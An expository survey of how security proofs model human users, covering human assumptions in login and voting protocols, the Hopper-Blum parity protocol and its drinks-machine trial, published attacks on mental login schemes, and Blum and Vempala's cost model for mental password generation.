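# Formal models of human users in security research

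## What it takes to put a person inside a security proof

A security proof is a mathematical argument that no attacker with stated powers can defeat a system in a stated way if certain assumptions hold. Cryptographers write such proofs for encryption, digital signatures, login protocols and electronic voting. Many of these systems rely on a person to type a password, read a distorted word, compare codes on two screens or check that a ballot was submitted as marked, and the security claim holds only if the person does that task. A human assumption is the part of a security claim that states what a person can, will or will not do. A formal model of a human user is a human assumption written precisely enough to use in a proof.

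Researchers have tried to design protocols for unaided people since at least 1991, when Matsumoto and Imai published a scheme for identifying a person over an insecure channel. Later work has modelled the user as a machine with very little memory, as a probability distribution over habits, and as someone who does whatever a stranger tells them. All these models are used in the same kind of argument, which this section explains first.

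### A login protocol and its proof

In *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, Katz and Lindell require any claim that a scheme is secure to come with an exact definition of security, a precise statement of any unproved assumption, and a proof that the scheme meets the definition if the assumption holds. In their account, every definition has the same general form: "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". The adversary is the attacker as defined in the proof. A passive adversary only watches, while an active one also alters messages or sends its own. The definition specifies what the adversary can do and how much computing power it has, but not what strategy it will use, because attempts to predict attackers' strategies have often failed.

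*CSCI 5440* (2020), a cryptography course at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, works through a simple case in which Alice wants to prove her identity to Bob, a server. The proof models both of these honest parties as programs that follow the protocol exactly. At registration they agree on a secret key $K$, a string of $k$ random bits. In the password version, Alice sends $K$ and Bob checks it. Eve, the adversary, has one chance in $2^k$ of getting in if she has seen nothing. Once she has watched a single login, she knows $K$ and can get in every time.

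The security definition is a game in two phases. Eve first watches $q$ logins between Alice and Bob, then tries to pass as Alice in a login with Bob. The protocol is secure against eavesdropping, with parameters $s$, $q$ and $\varepsilon$, if no adversary of size up to $s$ (roughly, the amount of computing in the attack) wins with probability above $\varepsilon$. A password is insecure even at $q = 1$, because Eve can reuse it after seeing one login.

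A challenge-response protocol does better. Bob sends a fresh random string $X$ of $n$ bits. Alice answers with $Y = F_K(X)$, a string of $m$ bits, and Bob, who also has $K$, computes the same value and compares. $F$ is a pseudorandom function, meaning its outputs look random to anyone without $K$. Nobody has proved this of the functions in use. It is a hardness assumption, an unproved claim that no feasible program can solve a given problem, in this case predicting $F_K$ at a new point after seeing its value at $q$ others. Blind guessing succeeds with probability $2^{-m}$, and the assumption is that no program of size $s$ exceeds that probability by more than $\varepsilon$.

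The step from assumption to security is a reduction, a proof that anyone with a successful attack could turn it into a solution of the problem assumed hard:

1. Suppose Eve wins the game with probability $w$.
2. Use her to predict $F_K$. Show her the $q$ known pairs of $X$ and $Y$ as if they were logins she had overheard, hand her the new point as Bob's challenge, and take her answer as the prediction.
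3. Her answer counts unless the challenge repeats one of the $q$ old points, which happens with probability at most $q/2^n$.
4. The prediction is therefore right with probability at least $w - q/2^n$. By assumption it cannot be right with probability above $2^{-m} + \varepsilon$. So $w \le \varepsilon + 2^{-m} + q/2^n$.

The lecture notes give the bound as $\varepsilon + (q+1)/2^m$, which is correct when challenges are at least as long as responses. For example, if challenges and responses are both 30 bits long and 1,000 logins are overheard, the terms added to $\varepsilon$ total less than one in a million.

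The same bound holds if Eve becomes an active attacker, posing as Bob and choosing the challenges herself, provided that $F$ stays hard to predict for someone who picks the points. A password fails against this attack, which is the simplest form of phishing. Neither protocol is secure against an adversary who relays messages between the two real parties. According to the notes, without further assumptions about the channel, no protocol can be.

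### Where the person comes in

So far Alice has been a program. Put a person in her place and the claim needs extra premises, of five kinds.

- A person can compute something. Somebody or something has to work out $F_K(X)$, and nobody does that in their head for the functions in use. Normally a card or a phone does it. In 2001 Hopper and Blum, in *Secure Human Identification Protocols*, took up the case of "the traveler who lost his luggage" and looked for responses simple enough for an unaided person to calculate.
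- Only a person can do something. Bob may care less about who Alice is than about whether she is a script that opens thousands of accounts. Websites use CAPTCHAs for this: automatically generated and graded tests that most people pass and that, by assumption, current programs fail.
- A person follows the steps. If Alice's phone shows her a login code, the design counts on her typing it into Bob's page and not reading it out to a caller.
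- A person's secrets are hard to guess. The proof took $K$ to be $k$ random bits, and people who choose their own passwords do not choose random bits.
- A person notices what is wrong. A phishing page has the wrong address, and somebody has to see that. Alice may look at the address bar every time, exactly as instructed, and still miss one swapped letter, which is why noticing needs an assumption separate from following the steps.

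The premise about guessing can fail when a person chooses the key. Suppose Alice has no device to store a long random key, so she uses her password as $K$. Eve overhears one login and learns a pair $X$, $Y$. Without contacting Bob again, she can compute $F$ at $X$ under each password in a list of likely ones until the result is $Y$. If Alice's password is among the million most likely, Eve needs at most a million evaluations, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds when $F$ is fast. The reduction is still correct, but its hardness assumption is about a random $K$, so it doesn't cover Alice's password.

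Protocol analysts have mostly left such premises unstated. *X Men* is a paper on security ceremonies, which are protocols extended to include the people who take part and their exchanges with their devices. According to the paper, the established tools let the attacker do anything it can, but model every other participant, human or computer, as an honest process that follows the specification. An honest process is a poor model of the people in a ceremony.

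People have little working memory. Hopper and Blum therefore modelled their user as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, citing people's "highly bounded memory". People also make mistakes and get tired, and attackers can talk them into things. *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid, 2016) describes people as "naive, careless, and gullible", and cites laboratory studies in which participants were bad at picking out phishing sites even though the experimenters had told them to look for them.

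There is also no standard person to model. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues point out that success on a test may depend on a person's first language or on a disability. A colour-blind user, for example, will do badly if the test requires telling colours apart. Users' motives differ as well. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* covers both users who mean to keep a system secure and users who don't care about its security but have no wish to attack it. The indifferent users are hard to place in a proof that allows only for adversaries and for parties who do everything right.

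A modeller can deal with this variety by fixing a set of behaviours and requiring the protocol to stay secure under all of them. Basin and colleagues start with a user who may do anything, then add rules that the user never breaks. Alternatively, the modeller can assign a probability to each behaviour. The first approach requires someone to check later whether real people ever act outside the set, while the second requires measuring how often they do each thing.

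### Proof and measurement

A security proof that includes a person establishes a statement of the form "if problem P is hard and people behave as described in H, then property S holds." The first condition is the hardness assumption, H is the human assumption, and S is the property that the definition of security requires.

Security theorems do not always mention the human user, H, explicitly. Hopper and Blum's theorem on passive adversaries begins "If LPN is hard, then Protocol 1 is" and goes on to state security against eavesdroppers. LPN, or learning parity with noise, is the problem of recovering a secret bit vector from sums of its bits when some of the answers are wrong. The theorem represents the user as a program that returns those answers. The claim that a person can do what the program does needs separate support. Hopper and Blum think a rigorous proof of that claim is infeasible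 in most cases without a "well-defined model of human computation", so they rely on intuition and, where that fails, on empirical evidence.

In *Ceremonies for End-to-End Verifiable Elections*, Kiayias, Zacharias and Zhang put H into the theorem itself. Their privacy result for Helios, an online voting system in which the voter's computer encrypts the vote, has all three parts. P is that the encryption scheme withstands an adversary who can obtain encryptions of messages of its choice. H is that the trustees, who hold the decryption keys, check with sufficiently high probability that their public keys appear correctly on the election's bulletin board. S is that the votes stay private.

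Kiayias and colleagues' result on verifiability, the property that voters can detect a false count, depends more on H. A corrupt computer could encrypt a vote for the wrong candidate, so Helios lets the voter challenge it. The computer must then open the encrypted ballot and show its contents, after which the voter discards that ballot and asks for a new one. She can do this as often as she likes before casting, and afterwards she can look for her ballot on the public bulletin board. If most voters challenge exactly once, the computer can encrypt the first ballot correctly and cheat on the second, and hardly anyone will catch it. Kiayias and colleagues prove that detection can fail when one particular number of challenges is too common, or when the number of challenges indicates that a voter will skip the bulletin board. They also prove that detection works if enough voters audit and their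 habits show neither pattern. An earlier proof for Helios assumed that voters make an unbounded number of independent coin flips, which no real voter does.

An H this exact can be tested against data, which Kiayias and colleagues collected from elections of the International Association for Cryptologic Research and from a poll of final-year computer science students. Neither group audited well enough. If voters audited as the cryptographers did, an adversary in an election with about 500 voters could overturn more than 3% of the votes and still have a 25% chance of escaping detection. Some of the association's recent elections had been close enough for that to change who won. Kiayias and colleagues also cite a study of a deployed verifiable system in which 23 of 747 people, about 3%, performed a check.

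P is also unproved. An unconditional proof of security for most schemes would settle questions in complexity theory that, according to Katz and Lindell, seem far from being answered. More generally, *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, notes that even a deductive guarantee starts from axioms whose universal truth people infer from past observations. But researchers can prove that P follows from another assumption they already believe. Anyone with a computer can also attack P, and each failed attack adds a little confidence. Designers can often make P safer to rely on by changing a parameter. Von Ahn and colleagues observe that a designer worried that 1024-bit numbers are too weak can move to 2048 bits.

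H has no such support. No theorem gives the share of voters who will audit, and von Ahn and colleagues state that a claim about how many people can pass a test "can only be proven empirically". These quantities therefore have to be measured, and each measurement covers only particular people doing a particular task under that day's conditions. If users' attention span proves too short, the designer cannot simply double it.

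If the assumption H about the user is false, the proof is still correct, but the system is open to attack. Katz and Lindell describe the same kind of mismatch in hardware. Engineers put provably secure encryption schemes on smart cards, and attackers worked out the key by monitoring how much power the card drew. The attack didn't reveal an error in the definition or the proof, because neither covered power consumption.

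How far a security result that involves a person can be trusted therefore depends on four questions about H. The first is whether H is stated precisely enough for data to contradict it. "Voters will check their ballots" is too vague, but a condition on the distribution of audits is precise enough. The second is whether anyone has measured H on the relevant people. Cryptographers are presumably more likely than the public to audit a ballot, which makes their poor showing more telling, but a good showing would have proved little about anyone else. The third is whether H holds when someone tries to break it. The definition of security lets the adversary choose any strategy, so a success rate measured among users whom nobody was trying to fool may be far too optimistic. The relevant rate is the one on a day and under a pretext that the attacker chooses. The fourth is how much damage a failure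 does. A new program that passes a CAPTCHA can open accounts from then on but, as von Ahn and colleagues note, it does not affect earlier uses of the CAPTCHA. A guessed password on an encrypted archive, by contrast, exposes everything in it, however old.

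## Login protocols a person can run without a device

The challenge-response login described earlier needs a card or a phone to compute the response. Hopper and Blum wanted a response that Alice could compute in her head at a terminal she doesn't trust, using the same secret for many logins, while Eve records every challenge and answer. Their 2001 paper defines what people can be expected to run, presents a protocol with a security proof, and reports a small trial with real users.

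### Two definitions

Hopper and Blum define an identification protocol as a pair of programs, one for the person and one for the computer. The computer must accept with probability above 0.9 if both hold the same secret, and below 0.1 if their secrets differ.

A protocol is $(\alpha, \beta, t)$-human-executable if at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the population can, with probability above $1-\beta$, carry out the person's part unaided and without errors in at most $t$ seconds. Hopper and Blum's long-term goal is $(0.1, 0.1, 10)$, meaning that nine people in ten succeed within ten seconds more than nine times in ten. They put their own protocols at around $(0.9, 0.2, 300)$, meaning that one person in ten succeeds within five minutes four times in five. For comparison, Asghar, Pieprzyk and Wang (2010), in *A New Human Identification Protocol and Coppersmith's Baby-Step Giant-Step Algorithm*,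 guess from everyday experience that a ten-character password is close to $(0, 0, 5)$.

The security definition uses the same kind of eavesdropping game as before. A protocol is $(p, k)$-secure against passive adversaries if Eve, after recording $k$ logins, can pass as Alice with probability at most $p$. Here $k$ can be smaller and $p$ larger than is usual in cryptography. A person would need decades to log in a million times, so there is little point in planning for more, and Hopper and Blum note that people already accept a one-in-10,000 chance of a lucky guess at cash machines.

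A reduction can establish $p$ and $k$, but researchers had to estimate $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $t$ by intuition or measure them in a trial, because Blum and Santosh Vempala had not yet proposed their model of human computation.

### Parity, and why Alice must sometimes lie

In the basic protocol, Alice's secret is a set of positions in a string. The computer sends a random string of bits, and Alice adds up the bits at her positions. She answers 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. An impostor who doesn't know the positions gets each answer right half the time, and so has a $2^{-m}$ chance of passing $m$ rounds.

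Take a string of four bits, with positions 1 and 3 as the secret. Write the secret as $x = (x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4) = (1, 0, 1, 0)$. Eve watches four rounds:

| Challenge | Alice's answer | Equation for Eve (even = 0, odd = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ |
| 0110 | 1 | $x_2 + x_3 = 1$ |
| 0101 | 0 | $x_2 + x_4 = 0$ |
| 0111 | 1 | $x_2 + x_3 + x_4 = 1$ |

Subtracting the second equation from the fourth gives $x_4 = 0$. The third then gives $x_2 = 0$, the second $x_3 = 1$ and the first $x_1 = 1$, so Eve has the whole secret. This procedure, called Gaussian elimination, also works on long strings. With $n$ positions, Eve needs only slightly more than $n$ answers, and a computer solves the equations almost at once.

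Now suppose Alice deliberately gives the wrong answer in the second round. The same steps lead Eve to $(0, 1, 1, 1)$, which is wrong in three places out of four. Errors do more damage in longer calculations, because Eve has to add many equations together and any of them may be false. If Alice errs with probability $\eta$, a sum of $s$ of her answers is correct with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2\eta)^s$. At $\eta = 1/7$, a sum of ten answers is correct 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a random guess.

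Recovering $x$ from answers like these is the LPN problem. It is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient program can solve every instance unless P = NP. Nobody has proved that the random instances Eve faces are hard, but Hopper and Blum conjecture that they are. The best algorithm they knew of needs a number of steps and samples that grows roughly as $2^{n/\log n}$.

Their proof that an eavesdropper must solve LPN to impersonate Alice is two sentences long and begins with the word "Obvious". Juels and Weis, in *Authenticating Pervasive Devices with Human Protocols*, gave a detailed reduction for a single round. Katz and Shin (2006), in *Parallel and Concurrent Security of the HB and HB+ Protocols*, pointed out that security for one round does not automatically multiply over many rounds with the same secret, especially when the computer must allow some wrong answers. They gave a proof that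 covers both complications.

These proofs apply to a secret drawn at random from all bit strings. With 200 positions, the user would have to add about 100 bits per round. Hopper and Blum therefore give the human user a secret of only $k$ positions, with $k$ roughly logarithmic in $n$. They also suggest using digits instead of bits. Alice then adds the digits at her positions and answers with the last digit of the sum, or with a random digit when she is supposed to err. The hardness of this sparse version is a separate assumption. The best attack Hopper and Blum knew tries every possible half of the secret and looks for two halves that fit together. It takes about $\binom{n}{k/2}$ steps, far fewer than the $\binom{n}{k}$ needed to try every whole secret.

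### The drinks-machine trial

To test whether people could run the protocol, Hopper and Blum had it connected to a Coke machine in their department's lounge at Carnegie Mellon University. Anyone who logged in got a free Coke. Students and faculty could first practise on a web page with a tutorial. The challenge had $n = 200$ positions, of which $k = 15$ were secret, and a login took $m = 7$ rounds with an error rate of $\eta = 1/7$. Under the protocol's rule, the computer accepts a login with at least six correct answers out of seven. In one week, 54 people made 195 attempts, of which 155 (79%) succeeded. Successful logins took 166 seconds on average and failed ones took 171.

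Hopper and Blum present the trial as evidence that the protocol is $(0.9, 0.25, 160)$-human-executable. The failure rate of 21% is below 0.25, but successful logins took longer than 160 seconds on average. The value of 0.9 for $\alpha$ describes the whole population, whereas the trial involved volunteers from a computer science department who could try as often as they liked. Hopper and Blum are more careful when they report the trial, and claim only that "some value" of $\alpha$ exists.

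The participants may not have worked from memory. In *On Limitations of Designing Leakage-Resilient Password Systems*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2012) found no sign that anyone had to memorise the 15 positions. They estimated from reaction times in the psychological literature that an average person would need 33 seconds per round, compared with 24 in the trial. The same method gave times close to the published ones for most of the other schemes they examined. They suspected that people at the Coke machine were reading their secrets off paper, which the word "unaided" in the definition rules out.

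The trial also used a much weaker secret than the one Hopper and Blum recommend. Their example of "ample security" is $n = 1000$ and $k = 19$, for which the best attack then known takes about $2^{78}$ steps. The same formula gives about $2^{46}$ steps for the trial's settings, a figure the paper does not report. At a billion steps per second, $2^{46}$ steps take less than a day and $2^{78}$ take over nine million years. In 2010 Asghar and colleagues found a faster attack, which requires storing a large table of partial results. An attacker who can store it needs about $2^{37}$ steps to find the trial's secret, or a little over two minutes at the same speed. By their formula, the stronger secret takes about $2^{68}$ steps. Nobody has reported how long people take to log in with the stronger secret, so the measured login times do not apply to the version with the advertised security.

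The number of rounds raises another problem. Even an Alice who never miscalculates, and who adds deliberate errors independently at the prescribed rate of one in seven, will sometimes make two or more errors in a login by chance, and the computer will reject her. The table shows how often she and a blind guesser would get in under the trial's rule and under a more lenient one, calculated from the binomial distribution. Hopper and Blum do not say whether the trial used bits or digits, so the table covers both.

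| Challenge | Correct answers required | Flawless Alice gets in | Blind guesser gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | 6 of 7 | 74% | 6.25% |
| Bits | 5 of 7 | 93% | 23% |
| Digits | 6 of 7 | 78% | 0.0006% |
| Digits | 5 of 7 | 95% | 0.02% |

Under the trial's rule, even a perfect user falls short of the 90% that the paper's definition of an identification protocol requires. With bits, no threshold works, because the lenient rule lets in far more than 10% of guessers. The first row also contradicts the paper's theorem on guessing, which bounds the guesser's chance by $e^{-2m/3}$, about 0.9% for seven rounds, when the true chance is 8 in 128, or 6.25%. The underlying difficulty, which Katz and Shin mention in a footnote, is that a computer that tolerates exactly the expected number of errors will often reject honest users.

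This fault is easy to repair. If the protocol uses digits and a threshold of five, it meets both parts of the definition. Alice does no extra work, and Eve gets no extra information because Alice's answers stay the same.

### Can people make random mistakes?

The proof works only if Alice's errors are independent and occur at a fixed rate. A die would help her make such errors, but she would not be running the protocol unaided.

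Asghar and colleagues say that sending a wrong answer with probability 1/7 "is not possible for most humans", and Juels and Weis remark that computer chips are better than people at picking random values. Both statements are plausible, but neither paper cites an experiment, and Hopper and Blum do not report what errors their participants made. The 79% success rate is only a weak clue. A user who made truly random deliberate errors and no arithmetic mistakes would succeed about that often, and real users presumably also got some sums wrong. Some participants may therefore have made fewer deliberate errors than the protocol prescribes, or spaced them out so that they never made two in one login.

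A user who never errs on purpose, or who makes exactly one deliberate error each time, always gets in if her sums are right, while a user who follows the instructions fails about a quarter of the time. Because the trial rewarded a successful login with a free drink, it favoured people who broke the human assumption.

Both habits let Eve recover the secret. If Alice skips the deliberate errors, Eve can use ordinary Gaussian elimination, which takes about 30 logins with 200 positions and seven answers per login. If Alice makes exactly one error per login, Eve can't tell which of the seven answers is false, but she can add up all seven challenges and all seven answers modulo 2. The single error flips the total, so Eve flips it back and has one equation that is certainly true. After slightly more than 200 logins, she has enough of these equations to solve for the secret. A user can therefore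 make errors at the right average rate and still reveal the secret, because the errors are not independent.

Katz and Shin's version of the protocol might catch such users, because its verifier rejects a login with too few errors as well as one with too many. This works for a device that runs hundreds of rounds. But in seven rounds, an honest Alice makes no deliberate errors 34% of the time, so requiring at least one error would reject about a third of her logins. Since the computer knows the right answers, it could instead keep statistics over many logins, but it would then be monitoring Alice's randomness and would need some way to improve it.

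### When the attacker chooses the challenge

Deliberate errors protect Alice against an eavesdropper but not against an active adversary. Eve can pose as the computer and send the same challenge several times. Alice's errors vary between repetitions, so the majority answer is probably the true one. Once Eve has about $n$ true answers to different challenges, she can recover the secret by Gaussian elimination. She can also send a string with a single 1, for which the true answer reveals whether that position is in the secret.

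Hopper and Blum's second protocol is meant to withstand this by replacing parity with a function they call the sum of $k$ mins. Alice's secret is $k$ pairs of positions. For each pair she takes the smaller of the two digits, then she adds up the results and keeps the last digit. For example, if the pairs are (2, 5) and (1, 7) and the challenge begins 4 8 0 6 3 9 7, she takes 3 from the first pair and 4 from the second and answers 7. She makes no deliberate errors, so the protocol doesn't depend on whether people can produce randomness. Eve can still write linear equations, but she has to treat every possible pair of positions as a separate unknown. For $n = 900$ that makes 404,550 unknowns, and she would need about as many answers.

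The function alone is not enough, since Eve could resend a challenge with one 9 changed to a 0 and see whether the answer changes. Alice therefore has to check each challenge before she answers it. The digits come in ten-by-ten squares, and she first tests that each square follows a linear pattern, which a local change would break. She then applies a second set of secret pairs to the challenge and checks that the result equals a secret digit. A forged challenge that follows the pattern still fails this second check nine times out of ten. If either test fails, Alice must refuse to answer, report an intrusion and agree on a new secret through a secure channel.

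Hopper and Blum describe the security of this protocol as heuristic, and estimate that the best attack using fewer answers than Gaussian elimination needs would take more than $2^{89}$ steps. Alice must do 96 additions and 24 comparisons per challenge. Reducing the chance of a lucky guess to one in a million takes six challenges, or at least 576 additions, and Alice must also find the right positions among 900 digits. At two seconds per addition, the sums alone would take 19 minutes. Hopper and Blum did not test the protocol on anyone, and consider it unlikely to be of practical use. The low estimate of 576 additions holds only if people can learn to spot a broken pattern at a glance, which is also untested.

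### What a small memory gives away

Hopper and Blum also concluded that a cleverer function mostly cannot give Alice more security for the same effort in any protocol where the secret is a set of $k$ positions and she deals with them one after another.

They model her as a finite automaton with $Q$ internal states. In the digit version, all she has to remember between additions is a running total of one digit, so $Q = 10$. Eve can exploit this:

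1. She lists every possible first half of the secret and computes the running total that Alice would hold at the midpoint of each recorded challenge.
2. She lists every possible second half and works backwards from Alice's answers to the totals that Alice must have held at the midpoint.
3. She looks for a first half and a second half that agree, and tests each match on further recorded answers.

If Alice's answers can take $d$ values, the work grows as

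$$n^{k\left(1 - \frac{\log d}{2 \log Q}\right)}.$$

When $Q = d$, as in Hopper and Blum's protocols, the exponent is $k/2$, so Alice memorises $k$ positions but gets the protection of only half of them. If she keeps a two-digit total ($Q = 100$) while still answering with one digit, the exponent rises to $3k/4$, but two-digit sums are harder to do mentally. She could also give less informative answers, which lowers $d$, but then she needs more rounds to rule out guessing. These exponents assume that no attack beats this kind, and Asghar and colleagues later found a somewhat better one, so Alice's real protection is lower.

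Asghar and colleagues tried to enlarge $Q$ without the hard sums. They lay the 200 digits out in a grid, and Alice uses the digits at her secret positions as instructions for moving around it. Her answer is the digit in the cell where she ends up. She keeps track of her current location, one of 200 cells, and updates it by adding one digit at a time. With 15 secret positions and a secret starting cell, the best attack they give takes about $2^{61}$ steps, against $2^{37}$ for the parity protocol with 15 positions, and Alice doesn't have to make deliberate errors. They recommend a new secret after about 340 logins because the final cells are not quite evenly distributed. They ran no user trial, but conjectured a login time of 213 seconds by scaling up the figures from the Coke machine. Yan and colleagues estimated 348 seconds from reaction times.

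### Two decades of leaking secrets

Quicker protocols were usually insecure. Asghar and colleagues recount that Wang, Hwang and Tsai broke Matsumoto and Imai's original 1991 scheme and proposed repairs that made it much harder to use.

In 2006 Weinshall published two schemes that relied on people's memory for pictures. In the more complex one, the user memorizes a secret set of 30 pictures out of 80. Each challenge shows all 80 in a grid. Starting at the top left, the user moves down from a secret picture and right from any other, then reports the number (0 to 3) at the edge where the path leaves the grid. Many paths lead to the same number, which was meant to hide the secret. A year later Golle and Wagner, in *Cryptanalysis of a Cognitive Authentication Scheme*, translated each answer into logical constraints on which pictures were secret and passed them to a SAT solver, a program that finds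 values satisfying such constraints. The solver found the secret in 102 seconds from 60 rounds, or about six logins, and in seven seconds from 100 rounds. The simpler scheme, with 60 secret pictures out of 240, could be broken in less than a second after about 12 logins. Golle and Wagner accept that a large enough set of pictures would defeat their solver, but expect the user's memory to fail first.

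Yan and colleagues looked for a general reason behind such failures. Suppose Eve lists every secret Alice might have and, after each round she observes, crosses off those that would have produced a different answer. A wrong candidate survives a round with probability $d$, where $d$ now stands for the chance of guessing an answer, so Eve narrows $X$ candidates to one in about $\log X / \log(1/d)$ rounds. Any change that makes answers harder to guess therefore makes each observed answer more revealing. To stop this attack, the list has to be too long to go through, which means Alice has to remember more. Statistical attacks count how often pictures appear together with particular answers, and stopping them requires each answer to mix many parts of the secret, so Alice also has to compute more.

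The challenges in a login scheme can leak the user's secret even when the answers do not. In the Undercover scheme, a hidden tactile signal scrambled the user's answers, so an eavesdropper could learn nothing from them. But no challenge showed two of the user's five secret pictures together, and Yan and colleagues used this pattern to recover the secret from the challenges alone after about six logins.

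The next table gives their estimates of thinking time per login and the number of logins after which their simulated attacks recovered the whole secret. The thinking times assume enough rounds to limit a blind guesser to about a one-in-a-million chance of success.

| Scheme | Secret | Rounds | Seconds per login | Observed logins needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex Hull Click | 5 of 112 icons | 10 | 93 | 2 |
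| Weinshall, simpler | 60 of 240 pictures | 20 | 121 | 105 (Golle and Wagner: 12) |
| SecHCI | 14 of 140 icons | 20 | 213 | 711 |
| Weinshall, more complex | 30 of 80 pictures | 10 | 221 | 65 (Golle and Wagner: 6) |
| Asghar and colleagues | 16 of 200 positions | 6 | 348 | no practical attack found |
| Hopper and Blum | 15 of 200 positions | 20 | 668 | no practical attack found |

Yan and colleagues conclude that an unaided person may not be able to use a secure scheme of this kind, and that designers will have to add a trusted device. They estimated times by adding up separate mental operations and left out error rates, so the exact seconds deserve little weight. The ranking is harder to dismiss, because every scheme in the table that takes less than five minutes is broken.

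If anything, the last row makes Hopper and Blum's scheme look safer than it is. Yan and colleagues give the scheme about $10^{22}$ possible secrets, too many to list, but the halving attack doesn't require listing them, and Asghar and colleagues had already reduced the work to $2^{37}$ steps for a secret of this size. Twenty rounds limit a guesser's chance to one in a million only if the computer requires 20 correct answers, and Alice is supposed to make mistakes. If the computer accepts up to two wrong answers, the guesser's chance rises to about one in 5,000. A safe version would therefore take longer than the estimated 11 minutes.

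### A chip takes the person's place

The parity protocol did find a use in radio tags, the cheap chips that shops and warehouses attach to goods. Juels and Weis noticed in 2005 that a tag costing five or ten cents has much the same weaknesses as a person. It can store only a short secret, has very little working memory, and can't run standard encryption. But a tag can easily compute parities and draw random bits from the thermal noise in its circuits. Engineers can also design it to make errors at a rate of one in seven or one in eight.

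Juels and Weis called Hopper and Blum's protocol HB and extended it to defend against active adversaries, naming the result HB+. The tag has a second secret, $y$. It sends a random string $b$ before it receives the challenge $a$, then answers with $a \cdot x + b \cdot y$ plus the usual noise. Eve can still choose $a$, but the unpredictable $b \cdot y$ masks what the answer would have revealed about $x$. Juels and Weis proved that an adversary who can question the tag must still solve LPN to counterfeit it. They suggest that Hopper and Blum may have passed over this improvement because it doesn't suit people, who would have to invent a long random string in every round. Strings that were not uniformly random could reveal something about the secrets.

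Gilbert and colleagues broke HB+ with an adversary who sits between the tag and the reader, alters messages and watches whether the reader accepts. Kiltz, Pietrzak and colleagues report in *Efficient Authentication from Hard Learning Problems* that other researchers then proposed at least four variants to stop that attack, and all four were open to attacks of the same general kind. Kiltz and colleagues built protocols from LPN that provably resist such attacks. They give a 500-bit secret and 250 repetitions as typical settings. At the pace of the Coke machine trial, 250 rounds would take a person more than an hour and a half, even with only 15 positions to add up.

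## A cost model for mental arithmetic and memory

In *The complexity of human computation via a concrete model* (2020), Blum and Vempala gave the general model of human computation that Hopper and Blum lacked. They count the steps of a mental procedure much as a computer scientist counts the steps of a program. Their main application is turning a website's name into a password for it. The user memorises one secret key and a public procedure, then recomputes each password whenever she needs it.

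### A person as a computer with two memories

In the model, Alice is a computer with a long-term and a short-term memory. Long-term memory has no fixed size. It is fairly quick to read but slow to write, so she writes to it only while preparing. Short-term memory is fast and holds two or three chunks, each of which points to an item such as a digit, a letter or a picture. Blum and Vempala use this limit instead of psychologists' classic figure of seven, give or take two, because they have found only two or three chunks to be usable. Alice reads the website's name from left to right. She can return to the start but can't step backwards.

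The processing cost of a recipe is the number of times the user reads from long-term memory plus the number of times she reads from or writes to short-term memory. Moving to the next letter costs 1, and so does recalling the digit that belongs to a letter. Adding 4 and 3 modulo 10 costs 1, while adding 4 and 9 costs 2, because she first gets 13 and then drops the 1.

The preparation cost, which covers learning the recipe and memorising the key, is a much rougher measure. It counts one unit for each chunk memorised, which gives 108 for Morse code and 272 for the Gettysburg Address. Yet Blum and Vempala observe that Morse code takes days or weeks to learn, while schoolchildren regularly learn the speech. They acknowledge that the measure ignores the help people get from meaning, rhyme and melody. They also put the cost of a random digit for each of the 26 letters at 78, but their own formula,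 which gives extra weight to rolls of a many-sided die, gives about 138.

For passwords they then set time limits: ten minutes to learn the recipe, two hours to create and memorise the key, including a lifetime of rehearsals, and one minute to produce a password. (The paper's abstract allows only one hour for the key.)

Complexity theorists usually treat a computation as feasible if its number of steps grows polynomially with input length, and infeasible if it grows exponentially. That distinction is useless for Alice because her inputs rarely exceed 25 symbols. At $x = 25$, the exponential function $10^{x/10}$ is about 316, while the linear function $10(x+10)$ is 350. Blum and Vempala therefore require a step count that is exact to within a small constant. When they limit the adversary's computing power, they also set a specific number of steps, usually $10^{24}$, which is more than the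 fastest supercomputer of 2018 could perform in a week.

### GMAIL, two ways

Blum and Vempala illustrate their recipes with a key that assigns digits to letters in order. A is 1, B is 2, and so on up to I, which is 9. Then J is 0, K is 1, and the pattern repeats. A key for actual use should assign the digits at random.

In the letter substitution scheme, Alice replaces each letter with its digit. G is 7, M is 3, A is 1, I is 9 and L is 2, so her password for GMAIL is 73192. Each letter takes three steps, for a total of 15.

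In the running-sum scheme, which Blum and Vempala call "Skip to My Lou", Alice starts with the digit of the last letter. She then goes through the name from the beginning, adding each letter's digit to her total modulo 10. She types the total only if it is below 5, so what she types doesn't show all the additions she does.

| Letter | Digit | Running total | Alice types |
|---|---|---|---|
| L (start) | 2 | 2 | |
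| G | 7 | 9 | |
| M | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| I | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| L | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The password is 2324. On average the scheme takes $5n + 3$ steps for a name of $n$ letters, or 28 for GMAIL. Blum and Vempala assume that a step takes between a third of a second and a second, so Alice should finish in 9 to 28 seconds. She types only about half of her totals, so a ten-digit password needs around 20 letters, which takes 103 steps. She can get the extra letters by adding a fixed phrase to the name. The 103 steps take 34 seconds at the fast rate, but at the slow rate they take 103 seconds, well over the one-minute limit.

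The running sum also shows why a person who can compute two functions may be unable to compute one after the other. A computer stores the output of the first function and feeds it to the second, but Alice may not have enough memory to hold it. Suppose she wants to apply the running sum again, to 2324. The procedure begins with the last digit, which she learns only at the end of the first pass, so she has to hold all four digits in her head. Alternatively, she could repeat the first pass and feed each digit straight into the second, but then she must remember her place in the name, two running totals and the digit she is adding. These are four chunks, and the model allows at most three.

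Cryptographers often chain functions. For example, a generator that lengthens a random string by one digit is enough for a computer, which can apply it repeatedly to produce any number of digits. Blum and Vempala point out that a person can't do this, so a mental generator has to produce its whole output in a single application.

### How many leaked passwords Alice can afford

Each website that leaks her password gives Eve an example of how Alice's scheme turns a name into a password. Blum and Vempala measure a scheme's resistance to such leaks with a number $Q$. A scheme has security $Q$ if, after seeing the passwords for fewer than $Q$ randomly drawn names, Eve has less than a one in ten chance of guessing the password for the next one. A repeated name counts as a win for Eve.

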